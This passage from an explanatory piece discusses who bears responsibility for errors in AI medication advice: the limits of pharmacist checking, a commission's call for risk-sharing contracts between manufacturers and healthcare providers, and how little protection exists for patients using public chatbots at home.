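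Holding the professional responsible for the final decision, on the grounds that they can reject the model's advice, gives a pharmacist a strong reason to check it. But checking works only if a person can reliably catch the errors, and the trial in Pakistan suggests that even trained doctors often don't. A pharmacist with a few minutes per patient also can't recheck all 66 pairs in a list of 12 drugs to find interactions the model missed.

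HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants responsibility to be shared, with contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers specifying who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after a product comes into use. The commission also wants patients to have access to redress when AI contributes to substandard care.

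Such contracts could assign each risk to whoever can best reduce it. A developer can test new versions and report known weaknesses. A hospital can supply the laboratory's reference intervals, connect the model to an interaction database and give staff enough time to check its answers. The pharmacist or doctor can then concentrate on information the software lacks, such as whether the patient takes every medicine on the list.

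These arrangements do little for a patient who uses a public chatbot at home, because no hospital has signed a contract and no clinician reviews the answer. The developer is the only other party involved, and it decides whether the chatbot asks for a missing reference interval or tells the user not to stop a medicine without medical advice.
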